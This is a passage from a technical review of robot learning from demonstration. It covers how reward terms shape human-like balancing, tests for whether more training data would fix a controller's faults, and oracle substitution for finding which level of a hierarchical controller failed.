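Yang, Komura and Li (2018) make a stronger claim in an earlier two-dimensional study, *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated robot learned to push off with its ankles and lock its knees, and they say that these behaviours emerged without any prior knowledge given explicitly by the designers. This is true of the movements themselves, but they derived the reward from the capture point and a pendulum model, and gave the height of the centre of mass five times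 the weight of any other term. Straight legs are an easy way to keep that height, so the reward may well have encouraged the locked knees. The ankle push-off is better evidence of something learned, because no term rewarded it directly and it helped the robot withstand forward pushes 19.5 percent above the theoretical limit.

Ferigo, Camoriano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Emergence of Whole-body Strategies from Humanoid Robot Push-recovery Learning*, trained a controller for the arms, torso and legs of a simulated iCub, a 33-kilogram humanoid robot. The robot tended to tip its feet in early experiments, so the researchers added a reward term for keeping the soles parallel to the ground. The finished controller used ankle, stepping and whole-body strategies, but it kept its feet flat because the researchers had chosen to reward that.

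Yang and colleagues count foot tilting among the human-like strategies, while Ferigo and colleagues treated it as a fault and trained their controller to avoid it. Both decisions are defensible, since tilting on flat ground can be a skilful recovery or a bad habit. But the two groups meant different things by "human-like", and a written strategy would have made the difference visible. Ferigo and colleagues also say that their robot's recoveries are less natural than people's and that it tends to make small jumps instead of full steps, probably because of its stiff joint control and the difficulty of simulating contact with the ground.

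Their experience also suggests that researchers can test whether a reward term produced a resemblance by removing the term, retraining the controller several times, and checking whether the resemblance remains. Several runs are needed because two runs can differ by chance. The test takes a lot of computation for a large controller, though Yang and colleagues' robot needed only about two days of training on one desktop processor.

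### Joint angles and footsteps in walking

The clearest example of built-in agreement is a simulated human walker. In *Learning a Control Policy for Fall Prevention on an Assistive Walking Device*, Kumar, Ha and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a motorised walking aid to prevent falls. Testing it on people who fall would be dangerous, so they first trained a walking policy to stand in for the human user. This policy had to walk like a person, because an aid trained with an unrealistic walker might fail with a real one.

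They compared the walker's hip and knee angles with published measurements of human walking and found a good match. It could hardly have been otherwise. The reward measured how closely the walker followed a recording of human motion. The policy's actions were also corrections to that recording:

$$q^{\text{target}}_t = \hat q_t + a_t,$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the recorded joint angle at that point in the stride and $a_t$ is the policy's output. A policy that always output zero would still command a human walk, although the walker might fall over while attempting it. Kumar and colleagues also gave the walker the proportions of an average North American man and a human-like sensing delay of 40 milliseconds.

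Their comparison of hip torque is a little more informative. They plotted hip torque against hip angle over one stride, which gives a loop showing where the joint adds or absorbs energy. The walker's loop covered a similar range to the human one but was not identical. The reward only penalised large torques and did not specify their pattern, but a body with human proportions that moves like a person needs roughly human torques.

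The footsteps after a push are the best evidence of the three. A recording of ordinary walking does not show where to put the foot after a push, so the policy had to learn this from the random pushes in its training. Kumar and colleagues pushed the walker with four different forces along its direction of travel. They compared each next footstep with the prediction of a model that Wang and Srinivasan had derived from the way people walk. All four steps fell within 4 centimetres of the prediction.

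Four pushes in one plane are a small sample, and the policy is compared with a model of steady walking rather than with people recovering from the same pushes. The 4-centimetre difference is also hard to interpret without knowing how far the pushes moved the foot from its usual place. If they moved it 30 centimetres, the policy had learned most of the human adjustment, but if they moved it only 5, a walker that ignored the push would have done nearly as well.

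## Telling whether more training data would help

When a model car's strategy is sound in gentle bends but wanders in hairpins, recording more laps and retraining could be a waste of effort. A strategy can look wrong in one region for at least four reasons, and more of the same data reliably fixes only one of them.

### Four causes and how to test for them

The recordings may contain few hairpins or none. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, use the term *undemonstrated states* for situations a robot still cannot handle when its teacher stops giving examples. To check whether a badly driven hairpin is one of these, the examiner scales each input by its usual range, then looks for the stored situations most similar to a moment from that hairpin. If even the nearest one is unusually far away, the hairpin probably lies outside the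 *training support*, the region of situations the data covers.

A stronger test is to retrain the controller with a few added hairpin runs and compare it with one retrained on the same number of extra runs from elsewhere on the track. If only the hairpin runs improve performance on the hairpins, missing data was probably the cause. The maze controller that He and colleagues repaired fits this pattern, since extra training from the troublesome starting place fixed the problem much sooner than extra training from random starting places.

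The recordings may contain two good strategies that do not work when combined. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a controller trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the actions recorded for a situation, which may belong to neither strategy. For example, a robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints in two quite different positions, but averaging the joint angles can put the gripper somewhere else.

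Plotting the outcomes of the nearest stored situations individually tests whether more training data would help. If the outcomes form two separate clusters, the data conflicts, and adding more in the same proportions won't change their average. Training on only one strategy solves this problem, but Datres and colleagues point out that the discarded solution may be the one the arm needs when an obstacle or a joint limit rules out the other.

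The alternative is a model that can represent both strategies, but it can still lose one. One common type uses a hidden random number to choose between strategies, and training penalises the information this number carries about the action. Under certain assumptions, Datres and colleagues prove that this information is at most $C/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's strength and $C$ is a constant. Reproducing two equally common strategies without error takes at least $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) units of information, so it is impossible when $\beta$ exceeds $C/0.69$. The examiner can check whether a strategy has disappeared by running the controller many times from the same state.

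Conflict may also be less common than these examples suggest. Datres and colleagues found little of it in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where ordinary controllers that give a single answer remained competitive.

If the best line depends on bumps in the road that the controller cannot sense, more laps will not teach it where the bumps are. In the data, a missing input looks just like conflict, because similar inputs lead to different outcomes. To check for one, the examiner can colour the outcomes by a quantity the controller does not receive, such as surface roughness. If the clumps of outcomes differ in colour, the next step is to add that quantity as an input and retrain on the same runs. If no plausible quantity separates the clumps, the people who made the recordings may have had different styles.

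**An unsuitable model.** Sometimes the model cannot represent the right answer. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, gives the simplest case, a linear model that predicts poorly because the true relationship is far from linear. Such a model could not learn to move further inside as a bend tightens and then stop moving inward at the edge of the track.

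The examiner should look at the error on the training data. If the controller cannot reproduce the hairpins it was trained on, and their outcomes do not conflict, the model may be too simple or the training may have ended too early. Training for longer and then trying a more flexible model on the same data can distinguish between these explanations. The more flexible model must also do well on hairpins that were not in its training data, since it could have memorised the ones it was trained on.

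### How a confident prediction can hide a conflict

Vallon and Borrelli's controller discards targets with large standard deviations, which they expect both in unfamiliar situations and where strategies conflict. If they were right, checking the width of the target regions would be a quick way to detect both situations missing from the training data and conflicting strategies.

The formula supports only the expectation about missing situations. The stored outcomes $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance. Once training has fixed the kernel's parameters, the variance depends on which situations are in the data and not on what the machine did in them. *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani, 2014) treats this as a general limitation of Gaussian processes.

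A small example shows the consequence. Let the kernel's variance and length scale both be 1, and let the noise variance be 0.01. With one stored situation, the variance at a distance of $d$ length scales is

$$\sigma^2(d) = 1 - \frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.01}.$$

The standard deviation rises from about 0.10 at the stored situation to 0.80 one length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away, close to its maximum of 1. Vallon and Borrelli want it to rise like this as the situation becomes unfamiliar.

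Now suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and the data contains $n$ runs through exactly this situation. The variance there is

$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{n}{n+0.01} = \frac{0.01}{n+0.01}.$$

An outcome of $+1$ means the car passed one metre to the left of the obstacle's centre, and $-1$ means it passed one metre to the right.

| Stored outcomes | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One run on the left | 0.99 | 0.10 |
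| Two runs on the left | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| One run on each side | 0 | 0.07 |
| 100 runs on each side | 0 | 0.007 |

If one run passes the obstacle on the left and one on the right, the high level aims at the middle of the obstacle, with the same confidence as if both had passed on the left. Any threshold that accepts a target based on a single run will also accept this one. Collecting more runs in the same proportions makes the problem worse, because the standard deviation shrinks while the target stays on the obstacle.

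A person looking at the drawing would immediately see the problem, because the target region sits on top of the obstacle. This is a good argument for Vallon and Borrelli's comparison with human intuition, but it counts against their interpretation of the variance. Their car would probably not crash, because the safe set excludes positions inside any obstacle the controller knows about, and the backup controller would take over. A controller that steered straight for the mean would not have this protection.

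The calculation assumes fixed parameters, but training chooses them using the outcomes, so conflicting outcomes can affect the variance indirectly. However, the usual noise term has one value for the whole track. Suppose the tenth of stored situations at the obstacle have outcomes one metre to either side of their average, and the rest have almost no scatter. The fitted noise variance would be around 0.1, a standard deviation of about 32 centimetres, which is too small at the obstacle and much too large everywhere else. The noise term also widens the target region fully only if the software adds the noise to its predictions. Vallon and Borrelli print the formula without a noise term, and in that form it can't be computed when two stored situations are identical, because the matrix $K$ then has no inverse.

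Other models can do better. *Regression with Input-dependent Noise* (Goldberg, Williams and Bishop, 1997) uses a second Gaussian process to predict how noisy the outcomes are in each situation, so the spread can increase near the obstacle without increasing everywhere. In Shah and colleagues' Student-t process, the variance also depends on the observed outcomes, but they change it by the same factor across the whole map. The spread in either model could indicate a conflict, though the mean would still lie on the obstacle. Plotting the stored outcomes is simpler and shows both routes.

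### The long straights

The racing experiment contains a real fault that more data would probably not have fixed. On the AE circuit, the car's speed and position differed from those of the fastest lap in several places, including the long straights around the 100-metre and 300-metre marks. When Vallon and Borrelli replaced the Gaussian processes with a neural network trained on the same laps, the errors appeared in similar places. They concluded that the training data could not be used well there, which fits their suspicion that the forecast was too short to include the next bend.

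We can check this explanation against the four causes. Two very different models made the same mistake, so the limitations of either model are unlikely to be the cause. (Vallon and Borrelli call the network's five hidden layers linear. Taken literally, this would make the whole network a linear model, but programmers also call ordinary layers linear.) Missing situations are also an unlikely cause, because the training data covered seven Formula 1 circuits, which usually include long straights.

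Conflicting driving styles are also an unlikely cause, because every training lap was a computed fastest lap. If the car was on the left of one straight and on the right of another, the track or the car's motion must have caused the difference.

The remaining explanation is a missing input, which the design of the forecast makes plausible. At its top speed of ten metres per second, the car covers 20 metres in the two seconds before each target, and on a long straight every curvature in the forecast can be zero. On the fastest lap, the car usually moves towards the right before a left-hand bend and towards the left before a right-hand bend. If the forecast is the same in both cases, the model will tend to average them, as it did with the obstacle, and the variance may not reveal the problem.

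Additional circuits would mostly add more straights with the same ambiguity, so the remedy would be a longer forecast. Vallon and Borrelli mention this but note that it requires more computation for both training and driving. Elsewhere they recommend the longest forecast the computer can handle. For the car, they chose the forecast distance by estimating from past laps how close a change in the track had to be before it affected the best path. That estimate may have suited bends better than straights.

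The examiner can make a first check without retraining. From the seven training laps, the examiner can collect every moment when the whole forecast was straight, plot the car's position two seconds later, and colour each point by the direction of the next bend. If the colours separate, the car's position depends on the next bend, which the controller's forecast does not include.

The examiner could then test Vallon and Borrelli's explanation properly by retraining two controllers, one with a longer forecast and the same seven circuits, and one with the original forecast and more circuits. If the explanation is right, only the longer forecast will reduce the errors on the straights. However, a longer forecast adds inputs, which makes it harder to find stored situations that match on all of them, so the controller may also need more circuits. If the longer forecast alone does not reduce the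 errors, the examiner should try both changes together before rejecting the explanation.

### Retraining on part of the data

An examiner can estimate whether more data would help, before collecting any, by training on only part of the existing data. For the hairpins, the examiner trains on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the hairpin runs, and each time measures the difference between the learned strategy in hairpins and the human one. If the difference still shrinks between three quarters and all of the runs, more hairpin runs will probably help. If it levels off earlier, one of the other causes becomes more likely. The examiner should again repeat the training several times for each amount, with a different random selection of runs each time.

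Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this for robot arms in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*. They considered eight factors that can vary between one workplace and another, such as lighting, camera position and table height. For each factor or pair of factors, they removed the demonstrations in which it varied, put them back in stages, and trained a new controller at each stage. They then fitted the curve

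$$\hat\Phi(n) = 1 - a(n+m)^b, \qquad a>0,\ b<0,$$

where $\hat\Phi(n)$ is the predicted success rate with $n$ demonstrations of the factor and $m$ is the number of all the other demonstrations. Four values of $n$ were often enough for a reliable fit.

For example, suppose adding 60 demonstrations with varied lighting to 100 others raises the success rate from 50 to 60 percent. The curve through these two points predicts 68 percent after another 100 demonstrations with varied lighting. If the first 60 had raised the rate only to 51 percent, the prediction would be 52 percent, and it would be better to work on something else.

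Zha and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones on five simulated tasks. One divides the extra demonstrations equally among the factors, and the other gives them all to the factor with the lowest success rate, much as an examiner might collect data wherever a drawn strategy looks worst. The table gives the average success rates after retraining.

| Choice of extra demonstrations | 20 extra | 100 extra |
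|---|---|---|
| Steepest predicted improvement | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal shares | 48.1% | 55.4% |

More data therefore does not always help most where a controller does worst. However, the averages combine tasks with very different results. With 100 extra demonstrations, the curves beat the lowest-success rule 45.3 percent to 28.1 percent on one peg-insertion task, but the two were nearly equal on a tool-use task, at 83.5 and 83.1 percent.

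On real robots, Zha and colleagues found that demonstrations with new lighting, textures and other visual changes helped most, while adding more object or robot positions helped little. They infer that the original demonstrations already covered the positions well. That is reasonable, but a controller that lacked a necessary input could also show little improvement with more positions. The real-robot curves are also imprecise, because each point comes from about 15 trials. At a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences an examiner would want to detect.

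The fitted curve also cannot represent data that makes a controller worse, because with $a$ positive and $b$ negative, $\hat\Phi$ can only rise.

### Tracing a behaviour to particular recordings

Some demonstrations do make a controller worse. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, describe a way to find them using *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The estimate uses the model's gradients, so there is no need to retrain the controller once for every demonstration. The score for a demonstration $\xi$ is

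$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout of the controller, $H$ is its length, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and $-1$ for a failure. The term $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the controller took in state $s'$ would increase if the recorded pair $(s,a)$ had more weight. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed runs more likely.

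In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable without changing how the bin looked. The controller always slid the bin and failed every time. After they used the scores to choose which demonstrations to keep or add, the success rate rose to 84 to 88 percent.

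Two of the four causes are present here. The demonstrations contain two strategies, and the controller has no input that reveals the bin's weight. More demonstrations in the same two-to-one ratio would probably have left sliding dominant. The drawn strategy would not have looked strange, since a person who did not know about the weight might well slide the bin.

Another robot had to pull a book from a shelf. It needed to pull vertically if another book was lying on top and horizontally otherwise, but in the demonstrations each motion was more common with one background colour. With a white background, the controller often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. Removing low-scoring demonstrations raised the number of successes in 25 trials from 11 to 21. The remaining dataset was smaller but better balanced, so the background colour predicted the motion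 less well.

These results also bear on how an examiner should choose new demonstrations, because a demonstration that looks skilful to a person is not necessarily useful for training the controller. In three simulated tasks with demonstrations of mixed quality, Agia and colleagues compared CUPID's scores with a method that favours varied but predictable movements. That method selected more of the demonstrations that people had rated as high quality, yet the controllers trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. With the recycling bin, measures of quality favoured the smoother sliding motion, the strategy that failed.

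The amount of data needed varied just as much between tasks. About 15 percent of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance on a simple lifting task, but removing almost any demonstration made the controller worse at fitting a square nut over a peg.

The scores are predictions, and retraining tests them. The scores treat each demonstration separately, so they may not reflect that two demonstrations are useful only together or that one makes another redundant. They also depend on which rollouts the examiner supplies. An examiner investigating hairpins should supply enough rollouts from hairpins. Agia and colleagues used 25 rollouts for each task on a real robot, and found that the rankings in their hardest simulated task took 50 to 100 rollouts to stabilize.

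Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the rollouts with a small set of good demonstrations. They score each training example by how similar its gradient is to that of its closest match in the good set. They don't average over the whole set because, they argue, an example of picking something up is little help in judging an example of turning a screw. They then average the scores over each recording and keep or discard it as a whole. When they selected single moments instead, they got many near-identical grasps and lost the reaching movements that led up to them.

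Lee and colleagues' method beat two similarity-based alternatives by up to 23.2 percent in simulation and 30.0 percent on real robots. The simulated test was fairly easy, with 100 successful and 100 failed recordings, and the researchers gave the method the number of recordings to keep. If a policy handles hairpins badly, an examiner could use a few expert hairpin runs as the good set and score the existing recordings by how well they support those runs. If none scores well, the data may contain nothing useful for hairpins, and collecting new runs is worth trying.

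*ATHENA* (2026) adapts CUPID's calculation to π0, a larger, general-purpose robot controller that works from camera images and written instructions.

### Showing teachers what the robot has learned

All these methods leave it to a calculation or an expert to decide whether more data is needed. Vallon and Borrelli make the more ambitious claim that a person can see this from the drawn strategy. Sena and Howard came closest to testing that claim when they showed people who were teaching a robot how much it had learned.

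In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm by hand through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area. In one condition, after each demonstration, people saw a picture of the paths the robot would now take from 140 starting points, with successes in green and failures in red. Sena and Howard measured *teaching efficiency*, the share of starting points the robot could handle divided by the number of demonstrations.

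The median efficiency was 7.6 percent without the picture and 13.4 percent with it. The second figure is about 1.8 times the first, an increase of about 76 percent, though Sena and Howard call it an improvement of about 180 percent. Without the picture, people tended to stop too early and only seven did reasonably well, while everyone came close to full coverage with it. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the participants seem to have taken the conditions in the same order.

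This supports the claim, but only where missing situations are the problem. The robot's learning method and inputs were adequate for the task, so better-placed demonstrations were always the right answer, and no participant had to recognise a red patch that more demonstrations could not turn green. A test of the full claim would need to include some robots with a missing input or an unsuitable model, and measure whether people stopped adding data and looked for another cause.

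The second experiment shows that it matters what is displayed. Thirty-six workers at a plant nursery taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. Some saw no attempts by the robot during teaching, some saw it repeat the last demonstration, and some chose which positions to test. The rest saw it attempt the four corners and the centre after every demonstration. Average efficiency was 23.5 percent for the group with these five fixed tests, compared with 12.8 to 15.3 percent for the others. Repeating a demonstration reveals little about other positions, and the workers who chose their own tests did not pick especially informative ones. An examiner should therefore display the strategy across a planned spread of situations, including some far from the training data.

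The group with the fixed tests taught more efficiently, but its robots were the least capable. It gave only six redundant demonstrations in total, compared with 39 to 54 in the other groups, and its robots could not handle 827 positions across all sessions, compared with 499 in the group without feedback. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so five of them took about two minutes of a 15-minute session. Sena and Howard suggest that people either ran out of time or stopped too soon. The five tests are worthwhile when demonstrations are hard to obtain and there is plenty of time, but when time is short, giving more demonstrations with fewer tests may produce a better controller.

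Feedback may also help people give better demonstrations later. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), beginners who received guidance became better at demonstrating dynamic movements, and the improvement lasted and carried over to other skills. Most of those without guidance varied the direction of their inputs but never the size.

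## Finding which level of a hierarchical controller failed

Extra training data is wasted if it goes to the wrong level of a hierarchical controller. When a car hits the outer wall of a bend, either level may be at fault, or each may work on its own but not with the other. Studies published since Vallon and Borrelli's claim about locating failures suggest that a drawn strategy can indicate a possible fault, but that confirming it usually means replacing part of the controller and measuring what changes.

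### Four checks

The examiner first checks whether a knowledgeable person would have chosen the subgoal that the low level was pursuing just before the failure, and whether the machine could have reached it. A subgoal can be sensible but out of reach. Suppose the target is on the inside of a bend, where a racing instructor would put it, but reaching it on time requires following an arc with a radius of three metres at six metres per second. The sideways acceleration is $v^2/r$, or 12 metres per second squared, and tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 can supply only about 9.8. The car slides wide, and someone who saw only the map would wrongly blame the low level.

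In the next check, *oracle substitution*, the examiner replaces the high level with a source of correct subgoals, leaves the low level unchanged, and repeats the runs. For the car, the subgoals might be points on a computed fastest lap. If the car now gets round the bend, the original subgoals were probably at fault.

The examiner then tests each low-level skill alone, such as braking to a given speed or grasping a cup. Finally, the examiner checks the link between the levels. The low level must respond to its subgoals, each skill must leave the machine in a state from which the next can start, and the high level must move on to the next subgoal at the right moment.

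A controller can do well on single skills and badly on whole tasks. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated kitchen robot whose low level succeeded in 80 percent of single-skill tasks. When a planner combined such skills into tasks of two to 15 steps, the robot completed only 19 percent. A drop like this could occur even if the planner and its link to the low level worked well. If each step independently has an 80 percent chance of success, the robot will finish a seven-step task only 21 percent of the time. An examiner should make this calculation before attributing the failures to the planner or the link.

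### Dividing the loss between the levels

Oracle substitution gives a simple way to divide the failures. Let $R$ be the success rate of the controller as built, and $R_{\text{oracle}}$ its success rate with correct subgoals, both in percent. Then

$$L_{\text{high}} = R_{\text{oracle}} - R, \qquad L_{\text{low}} = 100 - R_{\text{oracle}}.$$

The two losses add up to the controller's whole failure rate. However, the division depends on which level the examiner replaces first, as these invented figures show:

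| High level | Low level | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As built | As built | 40% |
| Perfect | As built | 75% |
| As built | Perfect | 60% |
| Perfect | Perfect | 100% |

If the examiner replaces the high level first, success rises by 35 points, and replacing the low level then adds the remaining 25. If the examiner starts with the low level, it adds 20 points and the high level adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, the high level accounts for 37.5 points and the low level for 22.5.

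The five-point difference comes from runs in which both levels are at fault. In the simplest case, out of every 100 runs, a perfect high level alone would rescue 35, a perfect low level alone would rescue 20, and five would fail unless both were perfect. The formulas above assign those five runs to the low level because it is still imperfect after the high level is replaced.

The average divides the blame fairly between the levels, but it doesn't predict the effect of any actual repair. An engineer with time to fix only one level needs to know that perfecting the high level would gain 35 points and perfecting the low level would gain 20. It is therefore better to report all four success rates, but this often isn't possible because a perfect low level is much harder to obtain than correct subgoals.

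### A high level that chose impossible subgoals

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) traced a failure to the high level and partly repaired it. They started with LeWorldModel, a planner that compresses each camera image into 192 numbers and predicts how actions will change them. It plans by trying many action sequences in the model, keeping those whose predicted result is closest to the goal image, and searching again near those.

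The hierarchical controller uses LeWorldModel unchanged as its low level and adds a high level that plans in longer steps. Each longer step is a *macro-action*, a list of 32 numbers that summarises a short series of ordinary actions. The high level searches for a sequence of macro-actions that should reach the goal, and the predicted result of the first one becomes the low level's subgoal.

The main test was PushT, in which a simulated pusher must move a T-shaped block into the position shown in a goal image. The goal images came from 25, 50 or 75 steps later in a recorded demonstration. The first two columns of results below show that adding the high level made the planner worse at every distance. The last two show the effect of the repairs.

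| Steps to the goal | LeWorldModel alone | With the new high level | With search kept near the training data | With that search and staged execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| 50 | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| 75 | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% | 22.0% |

To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the generated subgoals with true ones, taken from later moments in the recordings. At 50 steps, success rose from 38.7 to 73.3 percent. The high level therefore accounted for 34.6 percentage points of the loss and the low level for the remaining 26.7. The low level's figure may be too high, because if the pusher moves the block away from the recorded path, the next recorded subgoal may no longer be a good one.

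They also used a separate network to turn the generated subgoals from lists of numbers back into pictures, and compared these with the recorded camera images from which the true subgoals came. The generated subgoals were blurred, showed no definite position for the block, and did not match arrangements that the pusher could bring about. The network reproduced ordinary predicted states well, with a similarity score of 0.98 out of 1, so a general weakness at drawing predictions does not explain the blur. It might still blur a list of numbers unlike any in its training, but that would also suggest that the subgoal was strange.

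This is good evidence for part of Vallon and Borrelli's claim. Anyone who saw the blurred pictures beside the recorded images would suspect the high level, even without knowing how it worked. But the pictures do not show why the subgoals were bad. The cause could have been the high level's predictions or its search.

Caselli and colleagues separated these by measuring the prediction error at each stage of a two-stage plan. With macro-actions taken from recordings, the error was 0.081 at the first stage and 0.216 at the second. With macro-actions chosen by the search, it was 0.347 at the first stage and 0.011 at the second. The search scored plans only by where they ended, so it found macro-actions that the model predicted would finish almost exactly at the goal but pass through a badly wrong intermediate state. The low level received that state as its subgoal, which made the instruction useless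 even though the plan had an excellent score.

The first repair kept the search close to macro-actions that occurred in the training data. In the second, staged execution, the high level planned once at the start and gave the low level each subgoal for a fixed time, instead of replanning every few steps. With both repairs, success at 50 steps reached 64.0 percent, 11.3 points higher than LeWorldModel alone.

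The two repairs also provide a real example of the order problem. The success rates below are for 50 steps, with all the other planning settings held the same:

| | Repeated planning | Staged execution |
|---|---|---|
| Free search | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| Search near the training data | 34.7% | 64.0% |

Keeping the search near the training data lowers success by 0.6 points under repeated planning, but raises it by 22.0 points under staged execution. Someone who tried this repair without staged execution, with these settings, would have concluded that the search was not the problem. The two changes probably interact because a good sequence of subgoals helps little if the high level keeps replacing it, and sticking to a bad sequence doesn't help much either.

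Staged execution does not always help. At 75 steps it reduced success from 32.7 to 22.0 percent, probably because errors build up over a long plan and the controller cannot correct them. The best figures also slightly overstate performance, since Caselli and colleagues tried several settings for each planner and reported the most successful.

### A low level that failed with correct subgoals

The same substitution can also suggest that the other level failed. The benchmark *LADDER* (2026) has 145 tasks in which a simulated robot arm makes one to ten placements, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Each placement is a subgoal. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, breaks the instruction into subgoals, and a learned policy carries them out.

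The best of these systems completed about 25 percent of the tasks. Another version, in which the simulator supplied the correct subgoals and checked at every step whether the current one was complete, reached 29.6 percent. Errors at the high level therefore lowered the completion rate by less than five points, and errors at the low level lowered it by about 70.

Other measurements support the same conclusion. When tested separately on written plans, the best vision-language models correctly broke 93.1 percent of the instructions into steps. Half of the failed runs completed nothing after the first 28 percent of the available time. The low-level policy spent much of the remaining time moving about without reaching the object, so more time would have helped little.

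Single-skill tests alone would have made the low level look much better, since the policy succeeded in 85.4 percent of tasks with one placement. If each placement independently had that chance of success, the arm would complete about 45 percent of tasks with five placements. The version with correct subgoals completed 11.1 percent, even though it could retry failed placements. Some of the shortfall may come from more crowded tables and more complicated instructions, but it also suggests that the policy met situations during long tasks that it handled worse than the usual starting positions. A fairer test of a skill would start from states recorded in the middle of real runs.

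*LADDER* also includes systems that use programmed movements in place of the learned policy. One of them, PSP-Agent, used the same vision-language model and completed 40.1 percent of the tasks. GPT-Policy, which used the newer GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.0 percent. Both did better than the learned policy did with perfect subgoals, so the tasks were not impossible. These systems also plan differently and receive exact distance measurements from the simulator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the low level.

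The loss at the high level is small only in systems that check whether a subgoal is complete. Without this check, between 32.6 and 43.4 percent of subgoals failed because the system moved on too early and never returned. With the check, that fell to 3.4 percent. The instructions could be sensible in both cases, so a drawing of the plan that left out timing would not reveal the fault.

### A person in place of the high level

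Some subgoals depend on what a person wants, so a simulator cannot supply the correct ones. In *EDITH*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a robot that responds to requests such as "give me this muffin" by using video and gaze measurements from the person's smart glasses. The high level turns the request into a written instruction, selects the video frame that best shows which object the person means, and passes both to the low level.

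The robot succeeded in 48.6 percent of trials across three tasks. To locate the failures, Lee and colleagues had a person replace the high level and supply the correct instructions and frames to the same low level. Using the two losses defined above, they found that the high level accounted for more of the failures on average, although the balance varied between tasks.

The high level mostly erred by taking frames slightly too early or too late, especially when people made several requests in quick succession. The low level sometimes failed even with the right frame, for example when the frame showed a field of view unlike those in its training data. In a tumbler-sorting task, many of the low level's failures were simple handling errors.

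This use of oracle substitution is fairly convincing because people also chose the frames in the low level's training data, so the replacement frames probably resembled those it was trained on. However, the analysis used only two evaluators, and the size of each loss could change with people who point or look around differently.

Based on these results, Lee and colleagues suggest training the high level to choose better frames and collecting demonstrations from a wider range of people for the low level. For the learned-policy systems in *LADDER*, by contrast, improving the planner could add only a few points until the low level improved.

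### Correct subgoals that the low level does not know

Oracle substitution assumes that the low level can use correct subgoals at least as well as its usual ones. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) found a case where this was doubtful. Their controller's high level produces images of the intermediate states a simulated robot arm should reach, and its low level produces the movements. They repeatedly ran the controller, kept the successful runs, and trained both levels on them.

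After three rounds, the low level succeeded in 91.2 percent of tasks with true subgoals from human demonstrations and 92.1 percent with subgoals from the controller's own high level, so the formula gives the high level a loss of minus 0.9 points. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows that the success rate with "correct" subgoals is not necessarily an upper limit. The human images showed how a person had moved the arm, which was not always how the low level had learned to move it.

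Grislain and colleagues also combined levels from different stages of training. One version of each level had learned from human demonstrations, and the other from an equal number of the controller's own successful runs. The table gives the share of trials in which the arm completed five tasks in a row.

| | Low level trained on demonstrations | Low level trained on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
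| High level trained on demonstrations | 29.0% | 33.4% |
| High level trained on successful runs | 24.4% | 34.7% |

Retraining only the high level made the controller worse, even though the arm then came closer to the subgoals it received. Grislain and colleagues explain that an image leaves out part of the state, so the arm can match it closely while holding an object in a way that ruins the next step. This weakens the first check, because a subgoal can look sensible and be reachable without leading to success. HPL's strategy sets also omit part of the state, such as the car's angle.

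The retrained low level did better than the original with generated subgoals, because it had adapted to the kind of subgoal the high level produces. With true subgoals it did worse, succeeding in 87.6 percent of single tasks compared with 90.0 percent for the original, so testing only with true subgoals would have missed the improvement.

An examiner can reduce this problem by taking the correct subgoals from the controller's own successful runs instead of from a person, because the low level has already reached those states at least once. The distance between the replacement subgoals and those in the low level's training data is also worth measuring, in the same way as for an unfamiliar hairpin. If it is large, failures after the substitution are weak evidence against the low level.

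### Low levels that ignore their subgoals

A low level may also ignore its subgoals. Replacing them with correct ones would then not change its behavior, so the formulas would give the high level a loss of zero even if its plans were bad.

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) found such a low level in a robot-arm controller they had adapted from the general-purpose robot policy π0.5. The high level produces *waypoints*, each with a target arm position, a gripper setting and a duration. The low level receives the waypoint, but it also receives the camera images and the written instruction, which in training were usually enough on their own to predict the right action.

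To test whether the waypoints mattered, Xie and colleagues replaced each target position with the arm's current position, which in effect erased it. They measured

$$U = R(\text{plan intact}) - R(\text{targets erased}),$$

where $R$ is again the success rate. On a set of long tasks, the controller succeeded in 91.0 percent of 500 runs with the targets intact and in the same share with them erased, so $U$ was zero.

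They also measured how much the actions changed. The low level uses random noise to generate its movements, so they compared the effect of erasing a target with the effect of drawing new noise:

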